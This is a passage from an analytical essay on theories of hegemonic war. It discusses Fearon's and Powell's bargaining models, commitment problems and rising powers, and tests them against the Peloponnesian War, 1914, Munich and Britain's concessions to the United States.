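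Fearon illustrates this with the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan and did not expect it to dare attack, so they refused to make any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked immediately. Japanese leaders had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew better how much their own army had improved. They could not prove this simply by saying so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

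A rising state may therefore fight partly to show how strong it is, which gives Hawtrey's argument a more precise basis. Fearon adds that a state that others believe is declining may fight for the same reason if it is stronger than they think. In both cases, the state has this reason to fight because others underrate its strength.

Fearon is less sure that secrets explain most disagreements about strength. If they did, leaders would often take a rival's refusal to back down as a sign that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in any international crisis, although leaders often change their minds about a rival's willingness to fight. He suggests that the limits of human judgement may be a more important source of error. That explanation seems closer to Gilpin's idea of prestige, since a government can cling to an old view of its neighbour even when the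 evidence against it is public.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks that the Second World War became more likely as Britain learned more about Hitler. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became more confident that they understood Hitler's aims and that they were unwilling to satisfy them. If doubt were the only problem, learning this should have made war less likely. Powell accepts that Hitler remained unsure whether Britain would fight, and that this may have affected when the war began. But he argues that Germany and Britain would eventually have fought even if neither had been in any doubt about the other.

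### A promise that the riser cannot keep

Two states may fight even if they fully agree about their present and future strength. Suppose the riser's chance of winning is now 0.30, the same as its share, so there is no gap yet. Both sides know that this chance will rise to 0.55 in the next period and stay there. The incumbent has to decide whether to fight before a gap opens.

Let p1 and p2 be the riser's chances of winning before and after the shift, and let cD and cR be the costs of war to the incumbent and the riser. These costs now recur in every period after a war starts, and the war settles the dispute permanently. The discount factor d, here 0.95, is the present value of a benefit of 1 that arrives one period later.

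If the incumbent fights now, it can expect 1 − p1 − cD in every period. The total present value is

(1 − p1 − cD) / (1 − d).

If it waits, the riser can give it at most the whole stake in the first period, which is worth 1. From the second period on, the riser could get p2 − cR by fighting, so it will not accept less. This leaves the incumbent with at most 1 − p2 + cR in each later period. The most it can hope to get by waiting is

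1 + d(1 − p2 + cR) / (1 − d).

The incumbent fights if the first total is larger. Multiplying both by 1 − d and cancelling the common terms gives the condition

d·p2 − p1 > cD + d·cR.

With costs of 0.10, the left side is 0.5225 − 0.30 = 0.2225 and the right side is 0.195, so the incumbent attacks. With costs of 0.15, the right side rises to 0.2925 and the incumbent does not attack. The table shows the same comparison in total values to the incumbent. Its last row drops the assumption that the riser later settles for only as much as it could get by fighting.

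| What the incumbent does | Costs of 0.10 each | Costs of 0.15 each |
|---|---|---|
| Fights now | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Waits, and the riser later settles for the least it would accept | 11.45 | 12.4 |
| Waits, and the riser later takes as much as it can without a war | 7.65 | 6.7 |

In the last row, war is the better choice at either level of costs. Fearon analyses this version, though he counts the cost of war only once. Higher costs do little to deter the incumbent because a riser that can drive a hard bargain uses those costs to extract more from the incumbent. The condition derived above is therefore cautious, since it identifies cases in which the incumbent would fight even if it expected the riser to bargain gently.

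Both states would do better than by fighting if the riser could guarantee that it would keep its share at 0.30 forever. The incumbent would get 0.70 in every period instead of 0.60, and the riser would get 0.30 instead of the 0.20 it could get from war now. But in the next period the riser will be able to get 0.45 by fighting, so the incumbent has no reason to believe that it will still accept 0.30. War can therefore occur even if neither state is greedy or dishonest and the incumbent does not fear an attack. In Fearon's account, the incumbent fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the riser is stronger.

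In Powell's more general version of the condition, fighting breaks out when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides can save by avoiding war. A slow rise gives the riser time to compensate the incumbent before it becomes strong enough to stop making concessions. If the riser went from 0.30 to 0.55 in five equal steps, and gave up its whole share in the meantime, waiting would be worth about 13.0 to the incumbent, against 12.0 for an immediate war.

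The same mechanism appears in the chapter on shifting power in Powell's 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) also finds it in models of coups, civil war and politicians' attempts to shield their policies from opponents who may later take office. In each case, one side uses its power while it still has the advantage because it cannot rely on the other side to show restraint later.

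The rising state could solve the problem by making itself less powerful. Fearon cites the European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to allow others comparable gains. In 1914, by contrast, Russia could not have credibly promised to stay moderate in the Balkans once its army had grown. Fearon does not think that Germany's fear of a stronger Russia alone caused the First World War. German leaders initially hoped that Russia would back down, and the fear made them more willing to risk war.

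Concessions raise a similar problem when they make the other side stronger. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which a state can make a long series of concessions without a war, as long as each transfer of territory changes the balance only slightly. War becomes possible when one transfer, such as the handover of a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly. How large the change must be depends on who sets the terms. If the dissatisfied state sets them, almost any jump can be enough when both sides are patient. If the other state sets them and war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. The prospect of further demands, which worried Pericles, is therefore not enough reason to refuse a concession.

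An advantage in striking first also makes promises harder to keep. In the original example, with p at 0.55 and costs of 0.10, no share would keep both sides from attacking if striking first raised each side's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme situation. Smaller advantages still narrow the range of shares both sides would accept, which makes a misjudgement more dangerous.

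### Can states share first place?

Only one state can hold the top rank, so if that rank is all that matters, the range from 0.45 to 0.65 may be of no use. If the incumbent keeps the top rank, the riser gets 0 and prefers war, from which it could expect 0.45. If the incumbent gives up the rank, it gets 0 and would rather fight, since it could expect 0.35 from a war.

Fearon accepts the logic but thinks real disputes seldom work this way, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or take turns. The incumbent could keep the formal title and give the rising state trade concessions or territory that the rising state values at 0.45 or more. The two could also divide rank by field, with one leading at sea or in finance and the other in its own region. But prestige depends on what others think, so a public concession may look like an admission of weakness, and the incumbent may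 lose the reputation it was trying to keep.

Powell argues that even a truly indivisible prize does not explain war. The two states could hold a lottery that gave the riser first place with a probability of 0.55. The riser's expected value would be 0.55 and the incumbent's 0.45, each 0.10 more than war would bring. After the draw, however, the loser would have nothing and could still fight. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as another commitment problem. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

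Some disputes may become indivisible because of how leaders talk about them. Powell cites Goddard, who argues that whether territory seems divisible depends on how the claimants justify their claims. Fearon similarly argues that most obstacles to dividing an issue come from domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain. Alternating between two kings was possible in principle but would have been unacceptable at home. Leaders who have told their public that their country must rank first may find it equally hard to accept a division of rank.

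### Which side attacks

If the incumbent underestimates the riser, it refuses to concede and the riser attacks. If the problem is a promise that the riser cannot keep, the incumbent attacks. If the two states cannot share a rank, the one that would be left without it has a motive to attack. That is the riser as long as the incumbent refuses to give way.

The first two problems also occur at different times. In the example, the riser fights after a gap has opened between p and q, whereas the incumbent fights while p and q are still equal. A researcher who measured the gap just before the incumbent attacked would find none and might count the war as evidence against Gilpin, even though fear of a future gap caused it.

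Slow-moving prestige can also avert a preventive war. Suppose that the incumbent expects the riser's chance of winning to increase from 0.30 to only 0.35. The left side of the condition is then 0.0325, far below 0.195, so the incumbent waits. If the riser's chance actually reaches 0.55 while the incumbent still believes that p is 0.35, the incumbent offers nothing and the riser attacks. Correcting the incumbent's underestimate after the shift would have prevented this attack, but correcting it before the shift would have caused the preventive war.

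### What the models leave out

Most of these models have only two states. They can explain why a rising state and an incumbent fight, but not why most of the other states join in, which is part of Gilpin's definition of a hegemonic war. They also leave out the problem of an incumbent with several challengers, which has to consider how a concession to one will affect the demands of the others.

The models usually treat each state as a single actor. Gilpin did not, and Powell shows why the difference could matter. A governing faction may reject a settlement that would benefit its country if a victorious war would improve its own chances of staying in power. Its domestic rivals could promise to protect its interests if it accepted the settlement, but it has no reason to trust them to keep that promise once they are in office.

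Many models also assume that war destroys resources but arming uses none. When Powell includes the cost of arming, a state may choose war because deterring its rival for ever would be more expensive. If two patient states each spend 12 per cent of their joint resources on defence, at least one will prefer a war that would destroy 20 per cent of those resources. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. This explanation for war is close to Gilpin's account of a dominant state whose commitments outgrow its revenue, and it applies even when the rival is not rising.

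Even a complete model might not explain why a particular gap led to war. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that any sufficient explanation has to include chance. He compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, two crises with the same balance of power, the same division of benefits and the same fears could end differently.

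## Wars the theory claims as its own

Gilpin supports his theory mainly with histories of particular wars. He covers the Peloponnesian War at the greatest length, and historians know a great deal about the decisions that led to the First World War, so these two wars are good cases for checking whether there was a gap between power and prestige and which side attacked because of it.

### Sparta and Athens

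In the early fifth century BC, most wealth in Greece came from farming, and military power came from infantry. Sparta had the best infantry and led the Greek cities against the Persian invasion of 480 BC. Gilpin argues that the basis of power then changed. Warships became more important, which favoured cities that could pay to build and crew them. Growing trade across the eastern Mediterranean provided the money. The Greeks also learned to build strong fortifications, and once Athens had walls, it had much less to fear from an army that could beat it in the field.

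Following Thucydides, Gilpin traces Athens's advantage back to the poor soil of Attica, the region around the city. Nobody coveted the land, so Attica stayed peaceful and attracted refugees from wars elsewhere. When its population outgrew the land, Athens founded colonies and began trading manufactured goods for grain. After the war with Persia, it also gained an empire.

Sparta could not easily copy any of this. It was landlocked, but Gilpin thinks its society was the greater obstacle. Spartan citizens lived off land worked by the helots, an enslaved population, and their main concern was preventing a revolt. One revolt had already forced them to withdraw from wider Greek affairs after the Persian wars, and they feared that outside influences would start another. Gilpin is less careful about Athenian society. He writes in one place that a commercial class overthrew a hereditary monarchy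 and in another that it overthrew a landed aristocracy, although Athens had lost its kings long before the Persian wars. This error hardly affects his argument about ships and walls.

It is harder to say which ranks and rules had failed to keep up. Sparta still had the prestige of the traditional leader of the Greeks, but its treaty with Athens, the Thirty Years' Peace, was fairly new. It had ended an earlier war between the two cities in 446/445 BC. Athens gave up its footholds in the Peloponnese, the southern peninsula that Sparta dominated, and the ports of nearby Megara. Sparta in effect accepted the rest of the Athenian empire. Neutral cities could join either side, and Athens and Sparta promised to take their disputes to arbitration.

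Gilpin does not mention this treaty in his 1988 article, but it seems to have brought the rules into line with power about fourteen years before the great war. If a gap between power and the rules led to that war, either the treaty did not close the gap or a new one opened very quickly afterwards.

The crisis between Athens and Sparta began in about 436 BC with a war over Epidamnus, a small town far from both cities. Corinth, a Spartan ally with a strong navy, was fighting its former colony Corcyra. Athens allied with Corcyra in 433, partly to keep Corcyra's large fleet out of Corinthian hands, and was soon fighting Corinthian ships. It then besieged Potidaea, a Corinthian colony in the Athenian empire. It also issued the Megarian decree, which barred Megara's traders from the Athenian market and the empire's harbours.

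Megara lay on the land route between Attica and the Peloponnese. According to Gilpin, the Spartans feared that Athens would regain control of it and could then help a helot revolt. Sparta would have had reason to fear this whatever its rank in Greece, so the fear was not clearly about losing rank. Sparta demanded that Athens lift the siege of Potidaea, free Aegina and revoke the Megarian decree. Its final demand, that Athens leave the Greeks independent, would have meant giving up the empire. Athens refused these demands.

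The American historian Donald Kagan disputes the premise that Athens was still rising. In *The Outbreak of the Peloponnesian War* (1969), he argues that Athenian power grew quickly after the Persian wars but did not grow between the peace of 446/445 and the crisis that led to the war. Athens had lost its possessions in central Greece shortly before the peace and made no comparable gains afterwards. Kagan argues that the war was avoidable and came from misjudgements in a local quarrel that Corinth pursued and drew its allies into.

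Gilpin does not name Kagan, but he answers historians who think Athens had already peaked by saying that the Spartans believed otherwise. Distinguishing Athens's strength from its rate of growth resolves part of this disagreement. Athens was far stronger in 432 than in 480, even if it had gained nothing for a decade. Kagan's evidence therefore counts against the claim that actual further growth caused the war. It counts less against the claim that Athens's existing strength caused it, although the treaty had already accommodated much of that strength.

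Gilpin's answer also rests on thin evidence. Historians know what the Spartans believed mainly from Thucydides, and the claim that they voted for war because they feared Athenian growth is his own judgement. Because Gilpin took his theory from Thucydides, that judgement gives it only limited support.

Thucydides' account of the debate in Sparta in 432 also shows that the Spartans disagreed about whether time was against them. King Archidamus wanted to delay, because Sparta was not ready and could use the time to gather money and ships. Sthenelaidas, one of the elected magistrates known as ephors, called for war at once, and the assembly sided with him. Thucydides composed these speeches himself, but if he reported the king's position correctly, at least one Spartan leader thought waiting would help.

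Sparta's side struck first, in the spring of 431 BC, when its ally Thebes attacked Plataea, a friend of Athens. A Spartan army invaded Attica some weeks later. Thucydides reports that the Spartans later thought they were at fault, partly because they had refused the arbitration the treaty provided for. These events fit Gilpin's 1981 statement that Sparta started the war while it still had the power to win. They are harder to reconcile with his 1988 remark that the Spartan ultimatum forced Athens to declare war.

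The settlement of the Peloponnesian War is the part that fits the theory worst. A hegemonic war is supposed to bring ranks into line with the new distribution of power, and Gilpin argues that power had come to rest on ships, money and trade. Yet Sparta, which had lacked this kind of power, won in 404 BC, broke up the Athenian alliance and took over the leadership of Greece. It won partly by acquiring a fleet, which Persia helped to pay for, and this supports Gilpin's view of what power had come to rest on. He blames Athens's defeat on the abandonment of Pericles's cautious strategy and thinks the defeat leaves his basic point unaltered. Spartan leadership lasted little more than thirty years, until Thebes defeated Sparta at Leuctra in 371 BC. Macedon, a kingdom on the edge of the Greek world, eventually dominated the exhausted cities.

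### Which contest led to 1914?

Gilpin begins his account of the First World War in the nineteenth century, when industry spread from Britain to the Continent and nationalism spread across Europe from revolutionary France. Together, industry and nationalism allowed governments to raise and equip armies on a scale nobody had tried before. He names three conflicts that the alliances joined into a single war within weeks: the naval race between Britain and Germany, the dispute between France and Germany over Alsace-Lorraine, and the rivalry of Germany and Austria with Russia in the Balkans.

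The contest between Britain and Germany most closely resembles the pattern the theory describes. Germany had overtaken Britain in important industries such as steel, and in 1898 it began to build a battle fleet. Britain still had the largest navy and empire, and the trading order suited its interests. In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin writes that leaders in both countries saw the naval rivalry as the key to their security. Neither country could compromise without relying on the other for its safety, which is close to a commitment problem. Britain settled disputes with its other main rivals so that it could concentrate on Germany.

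But Germany also feared that Russia would overtake it. Russia had a far larger population, its industry was growing fast, and it was enlarging its army and building railways towards its western border. The German war plan, named after General Alfred von Schlieffen, relied on defeating France and then turning east before Russia had fully mobilized its army.

In *Roundtable XII-2*, DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) debate a book by the political scientist Steve Chan that criticises theories of this kind. One of the reviewers, Jack Levy, agrees with Chan that German leaders saw Russia's rise as the main threat before the First World War. Levy considers the naval race with Britain basically over by 1911–12, when Germany turned back to the Continent and the two countries reached a détente. The race left tensions behind, but he thinks they mattered less than the competition on land. He adds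 that German leaders feared having to fight Russia and its ally France, both at full strength, once the Russian army could mobilise quickly, rather than a war with Russia alone.

In each contest, either state might attack. An underrated rising state may fight to prove its strength, and a declining state may fight before it declines further.

| Contest | If an underrated rising state attacks | If a declining state attacks |
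|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany | Germany attacks Britain | Britain attacks Germany |
| Germany and Russia | Russia attacks Germany | Germany attacks Russia |

Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914 and on France two days later. Britain declared war on Germany after German troops entered Belgium. German leaders had tried to persuade Britain to stay neutral, which would be odd if they had wanted a war to settle whether Germany or Britain ranked higher. Britain, whose lead was shrinking, did not launch a preventive war. Of the four possibilities in the table, an attack by a Germany that feared Russian growth comes closest to what happened.

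The First World War fits the theory imperfectly. Austria-Hungary, which had its own fears of decline, had already attacked Serbia with German support, and Russia ordered general mobilisation before Germany did. Fearon's point that German leaders at first hoped Russia would back down still applies.

If Russia was Germany's main worry, 1914 is a good example for Gilpin of a great power that fought because it thought its position would worsen. It is a poorer example of a dominant state fighting its challenger, because Germany did not govern the international system and Russia was not about to take it over. Gilpin's conditions allow for this, since they require only that one or more great powers fear the future. But they are so loose that the theory could accommodate a German attack on either Britain or Russia, because Germany counts as a rising state compared with Britain and a declining one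 compared with Russia.

Levy connects the two contests in a way that makes better sense of the war. Britain had tried for centuries to stop any state from dominating the Continent, because such a state could have used the Continent's resources to challenge Britain overseas. Fear of Russia can help explain why Germany went to war, and fear of a German-dominated Europe can help explain why Britain joined. Levy thinks balance-of-power theory, which concerns armies and alliances within Europe, is a better starting point for both world wars than a theory about one state overtaking another.

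Other researchers have not settled who attacks during such shifts either. According to Levy, Organski argued in 1958 that the rising challenger attacks before it catches up. In 1980 Organski and Jacek Kugler concluded that it attacks after it pulls ahead. Levy objects to the earlier version because a challenger that is still growing would do better to wait. He regards an attack by the rising state and a preventive war by the declining one as alternative routes to war. In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, he complains that researchers have paid far too little attention to which route states actually took.

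### The peace that did not hold

Gilpin thinks the Treaty of Versailles, unlike the other great European peace settlements, did not reflect the balance of power. The statesmen of 1919 outlawed war except in self-defence and created the League of Nations, whose members had to act together against an aggressor. In Gilpin's theory, rules last when the strongest states have the means and the motive to enforce them, and a legal duty alone cannot give them either.

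He does not list the realities the treaty ignored, but they are easy to identify. The European armies had exhausted one another, and American intervention helped to decide the war. The US Senate then rejected the treaty, and the United States never joined the League. Germany lost territory and most of its army but kept enough people and industry to become the strongest state on the Continent again. Revolutionary Russia had no seat at the conference. Britain and France therefore had to enforce an order they had not been strong enough to establish by themselves.

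After the First World War, new states replaced much of the German, Russian and Austro-Hungarian empires in eastern and central Europe, and the victors divided most of the Ottoman Empire's Arab lands between them. Gilpin judged that the war also ended Europe's domination of world politics. But it left the ranking of the great powers unclear, because the most powerful country, the United States, declined to lead. Gilpin's theory barely addresses states that can lead but choose not to.

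The explanation for the treaty's failure is plausible but easy to reach with hindsight, because a historian can infer whether a settlement matched the balance of power from whether it lasted. A fair test would have to measure the match in 1919 without relying on what happened in 1939. The same problem arises with the Spartan victory of 404 BC. Neither war produced a stable order, although Gilpin treats such wars as the usual way a system gets one.

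### Two harder fits

It is hard to say which state was dominant and which was the challenger in the Thirty Years' War. Gilpin admits that it can be seen as a series of separate wars, but he argues that the issues united it, above all whether the Habsburgs or independent states would organise Europe. Yet the Habsburgs were both the leading dynasty and the side trying to extend its control. Sweden, the fastest-rising power in the north, entered only in 1630, twelve years after the fighting began, and France displaced Spain as the leading continental power during the war. The wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon involved a clearer rivalry, since Britain and France had been competing for primacy for nearly a century. The timing still fits the theory poorly, because France introduced mass conscription, which Gilpin considers the most important change in the nature of power, in 1793, more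 than a year after it had gone to war. His claim about settlements fits these wars better. The Congress of Vienna set up a balance on the Continent that lasted until German unification, and British naval power kept the world economy open to trade.

### Which wars belong on the list?

Gilpin chose his wars because they changed who led the system. Goldstein explains in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* that Jack Levy compared several scholars' lists in a 1985 article, *Theories of General War*, and showed that different assumptions about world politics had led them to count different wars. Levy proposed three criteria of his own and arrived at ten wars. In *Old Wars Future Wars*, the political scientist Joseph Nye also counts ten since the modern state system began, each involving a majority of the major powers and a high number of battle deaths. He thinks only some of the ten stand out for their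 effect on the hierarchy of states.

The table compares Levy's list with both of Gilpin's for the modern period. It also includes Modelski's list, which emphasises naval power, and one by the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who looked for long, destructive wars on land.

| War | Gilpin, 1981 | Gilpin, 1988 | Modelski | Wallerstein | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian wars, from 1494 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
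| Dutch revolt and Spanish Armada, to 1609 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–1648 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wars of Louis XIV, to 1713 | Yes | No | From 1688 | No | Yes, as three wars |
| War of the Austrian Succession, 1739–1748 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Seven Years' War, 1755–1763 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| French Revolution and Napoleon, 1792–1815 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
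| The two world wars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the wars of 1792–1815 and the two world wars appear on all five lists. The lists disagree most about the years between 1648 and 1792. Gilpin's later account treats the wars of this period as mostly limited, but Levy counts five of them as general wars. If Levy is right about their scale, most of the great powers fought one another five times without producing what Gilpin's later account would call a hegemonic war. A theory of why wars become very large would have to explain these five as well.

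Levy's approach lets a researcher identify a general war without first deciding whether it changed the leadership of the system. But it still begins with wars, so like Gilpin's lists it leaves out the shifts in power that did not end in one. The omission matters because uneven growth is so common that some state will almost always have been gaining on another in the decades before a great war. In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, Levy praises Gilpin's 1981 book as rich in theory and well grounded in history, but notes that it never led to a sustained programme of empirical tests.

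### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison starts from rivalries, which should avoid part of this problem. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* summarises the evidence for his book *Destined for War* (2017). It contains sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war.

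The project's results depend on how Allison's team decided which states were rising and which were ruling. Graduate students and faculty at New York University who set out to replicate the project point out that it formally defines neither term. The team relied on history books and used one series, *The New Cambridge Modern History*, to settle disagreements among historians. The project does set a fixed threshold for war, a thousand deaths a year. Because the New York University group used the same variables, methods and literature as the original, its study can check how consistently Allison's team applied its approach, but it is a weaker check on the approach itself.

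Estimates of how often one leading state has overtaken another vary widely. Chan finds only one clear case in history, when the United States passed Britain. Levy adds at least two more, when England replaced the Dutch Republic as the leading naval and commercial power and when France replaced Spain as the leading power on the Continent. Allison reaches sixteen partly because he also includes rising powers that threatened to displace a rival but failed. For example, he lists the wars between England and the Dutch Republic from 1652 to 1674, in which the Dutch remained dominant at sea.

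Some of the cases also overlap. The Habsburgs are the rising power against France, then the ruling power against the Ottoman Empire and Sweden. The wars with France and the Ottomans were closely connected, because the French king sought an Ottoman alliance after the Habsburgs had defeated him. The Belfer Center treats the Ottoman rivalry as a single case, with wars from 1526 to 1699. Almost any two neighbouring empires would have fought at some point in more than 170 years.

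Twelve out of sixteen is 75 per cent, but the figure is very imprecise because there are so few cases. Changing the outcome of one case would move it by about six percentage points. Even if the cases were independent and drawn at random, which they are not, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 50 to 90 per cent. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania criticises the unclear definitions, the neglect of other causes of war and the selection of cases. He notes that Allison discusses the objection that the data set is too small.

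Even a perfectly coded set of rivalries would need a comparison group. To learn whether a rising challenger makes war more likely, researchers need to know how often great powers fought when neither threatened to displace the other. If they fought in 75 per cent of those cases too, the challenge made no difference. European powers fought each other so often in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries that the comparison could change the result considerably.

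Levy also objects that Allison presents the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany, adding only a few pages on Germany and Russia that do not affect the main argument. He further objects that the case file combines struggles for regional dominance with struggles for global leadership. He cites William Thompson's criticism that Allison does not ask whether the two kinds differ in how often they lead to war.

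A more basic problem for Gilpin's theory is that the cases record shifts in power but contain little systematic evidence about prestige. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes continuing work on measures of national power and on how changes in power affect perceptions of it. Without measures of perceived power, the sixteen cases cannot show whether war was more likely when a state's reputation had fallen behind its strength.

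### Do shifts come before the wars or after them?

In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) reject most of the historical claims behind power transition theory. They find that transitions between leading states were very rare, mostly peaceful, and seldom produced by differences in economic growth. Transitions more often resulted from wars than caused them. Wars between rising and dominant states were infrequent, and neither side fought mainly to defend or change the international order.

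Their conclusion that transitions are mostly peaceful can be consistent with Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases. Allison includes states that challenged the leader and lost the war, although no transition took place in those cases. Challenges could therefore have often led to war even if completed transitions were usually peaceful.

Lebow and Valentino criticize power transition theory, and some of their criticism does not apply to Gilpin. His theory does not require one state to overtake another before a war. A rising state can be strong enough to resent the existing terms while still weaker than the leader, as Japan was in 1904 in Fearon's example. Gilpin also expects wars to change the distribution of power, so he can accept that many transitions followed wars. Two of their other findings are harder to reconcile with his theory. They find that growth rates had little to do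 with these shifts in power, whereas uneven growth drives Gilpin's whole cycle. They also find that wars rarely resolved the conflicts of interest that the shifts created.

Lebow and Valentino also find that no state has long been able to order the international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers. Gilpin can partly answer this because he allows for several states governing a system together. But if that was the normal arrangement, few of the wars he cites were simple contests between one dominant state and one challenger.

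J. Patrick Rhamey, another contributor to the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, defends power transition theory by arguing that it concerns probabilities. War becomes more likely when two states are about equally strong, and more likely still when one of them is also dissatisfied. A few exceptions cannot refute such a claim. Rhamey accepts that there have been too few transitions at the top of the system for reliable statistics, and says that researchers have responded by studying regional rivalries and less powerful states. This gives them many more cases, but a finding about neighbouring middle powers may not apply to a war over leadership of the whole system.

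## Power shifts settled without a hegemonic war

A study of great wars alone will miss the shifts in power that ended without one. Gilpin accepted that such cases existed, but he knew of none in which a dominant power had willingly handed over leadership of the whole system to avoid a war. Britain accommodated the United States around 1900. The Soviet Union gave up its European empire in 1989 and fell apart two years later. Neither fought the rival it was losing ground to. The theory has to explain these outcomes and also why concessions to Germany failed in the 1930s.

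### Carr's case for peaceful change

Carr, in *Peaceful Change* (reprinted in 2016), starts from Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself. A legislature can change a country's laws when circumstances change, but relations between states had no equivalent. The League of Nations could advise its members to reconsider outdated treaties, but it could not compel them, and no member ever got a treaty revised this way.

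Carr looked to industrial disputes for a better model. Workers had won concessions by threatening to strike, and over time they and their employers had learned to bargain with few strikes. He hoped dissatisfied states could win concessions in a similar way, at first by threatening force and later through a regular procedure. This reasoning underlies his two conditions, real pressure from the challenger and a duty on the dominant states to concede more.

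One weakness of the analogy is that states have no equivalent of the government that can keep a strike from turning violent or the court that can enforce a wage agreement. Gilpin adds that peaceful change is unlikely without shared values and interests, and that even within a country it has limits, which people may exceed at the risk of civil war.

Carr's contemporaries took the chapter seriously even when they disliked the book. According to *Myth of the First Great Debate*, the liberal writer Norman Angell called the chapter brilliant and most useful but condemned the book as moral nihilism. In *‘Peaceful change’ in International Relations*, Kristensen (2019) recovers a much wider interwar debate, in which scholars also considered legal procedures and ways to build a shared community. He thinks later writers have mostly known the problem of peaceful change in the realist form Carr and Gilpin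 gave it. He also describes the idea's troubled relationship with appeasement, which has affected its reputation ever since.

### Concessions to Germany

Gilpin argued that Britain and France met German demands only once Germany was strong enough to want more. In 1931, for example, French pressure made the German republic and Austria drop a planned customs union. In 1938 Hitler annexed Austria, and Britain and France only protested. The same thing happened with arms. The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men. Hitler announced conscription in March 1935, and three months later Britain agreed to let Germany build a fleet up to 35 per cent the size of the British one.

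The victors did make some concessions while Germany was weak. They reduced its reparations in 1924 and 1929, withdrew their last troops from the Rhineland in 1930, five years early, and in effect gave up reparations in July 1932. German moderates gained little from this. The Nazi share of the vote was under 3 per cent in 1928. It reached 18 per cent in September 1930, less than three months after the troops left, and 37 per cent in July 1932, the month of the reparations agreement. The Depression influenced these results far more than diplomacy did, but the dates still make it harder to argue that earlier generosity would have been enough.

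In September 1938, Britain and France agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. *What's the context* (2013), an article on the British government's history blog, explains the choice from Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain's point of view. The Dominions did not think Czechoslovakia was worth a European war, the League of Nations offered no practical help, and Chamberlain believed that the British people did not want to fight. Few of his colleagues were ready to say otherwise. These are reasons for avoiding a war and have little to do with whether Germany's claim was just. Hitler also signed a statement promising to work for better relations with Britain, but the National WWII Museum's *Appeasement and ‘Peace for Our Time’* quotes him as saying that the paper was "of no significance whatsoever."

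Carr's first edition described the Munich negotiations as the nearest thing in recent years to peaceful change on a major issue. Schwarz (2015) points out in *E.H. Carr and the Realities of World Politics* that the book appeared barely two months after the war began. Carr later removed the passage.

One explanation for the failure is bad timing. The other is that Hitler wanted more than Britain and France could have given him at any time, which is close to Powell's view of why the war came. Both can be right, since earlier concessions might have satisfied a previous German government even if none would have satisfied Hitler. Carr misjudged Hitler, but that does not show that concessions to a rising state always fail.

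The 1930s also fit poorly with the claim that declining states prefer to fight. In 1933 Britain and France were much stronger than Germany and could see that it was rearming. For several years they could have fought a preventive war on good terms, but they did not.

### What Britain gave the United States

In 1895 Britain and Venezuela disagreed about the border of British Guiana, a colony in South America. The United States had no claim to the land but insisted that Britain accept arbitration, citing the Monroe Doctrine, its policy of opposing European expansion in the Americas. Richard Olney, the Secretary of State, told Britain that the United States was practically sovereign on the continent. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, replied that the doctrine had no standing in international law.

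On 17 December President Grover Cleveland asked Congress to pay for a commission that would determine the border, and said the United States should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it. Congress quickly voted the money. In January 1896 the British cabinet decided to seek a settlement, and Britain later agreed to arbitration.

Gilpin says that the border settlement followed American wishes. The procedure did, but the result favored Britain. In 1899 the tribunal awarded it roughly nine-tenths of the disputed land, although Venezuela kept the mouth of the Orinoco River. Britain had, however, given up its position that its disputes in the Americas did not concern the United States. It made further concessions over the next few years.

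| Dispute | What Britain conceded | What Britain kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan border, 1895–1899 | Rank: the right of the United States to intervene in British disputes in the Americas | Most of the land |
| Central American canal, 1901 | Rules: an 1850 treaty under which neither country could control a canal alone | Equal tolls for ships of all nations |
| Alaska boundary, 1903 | Territory: most of what Canada had claimed, including its outlets to the sea | Two small islands and better relations with Washington |

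The Alaska tribunal had three American members, two Canadians and one Briton, Lord Alverstone, who voted with the Americans. President Theodore Roosevelt had signaled that he was prepared to use troops if the tribunal failed to reach a decision. Canada had the weaker legal case, but many Canadians thought that Britain had sacrificed their interests to please the United States, and began to want control of their own foreign policy. A state can make concessions more easily when another country bears much of the loss, as Czechoslovakia did in 1938.

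Britain made these concessions without any promise that the demands would stop. The two governments had negotiated a treaty in 1897 that would have required arbitration of major disputes. The US Senate weakened it with amendments, then voted 43 to 26 in favor, three votes short of the two-thirds needed to approve it. According to the bargaining models, a declining state should worry most in this sort of situation, because the rising state has refused to bind itself.

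### Why Britain did not fight

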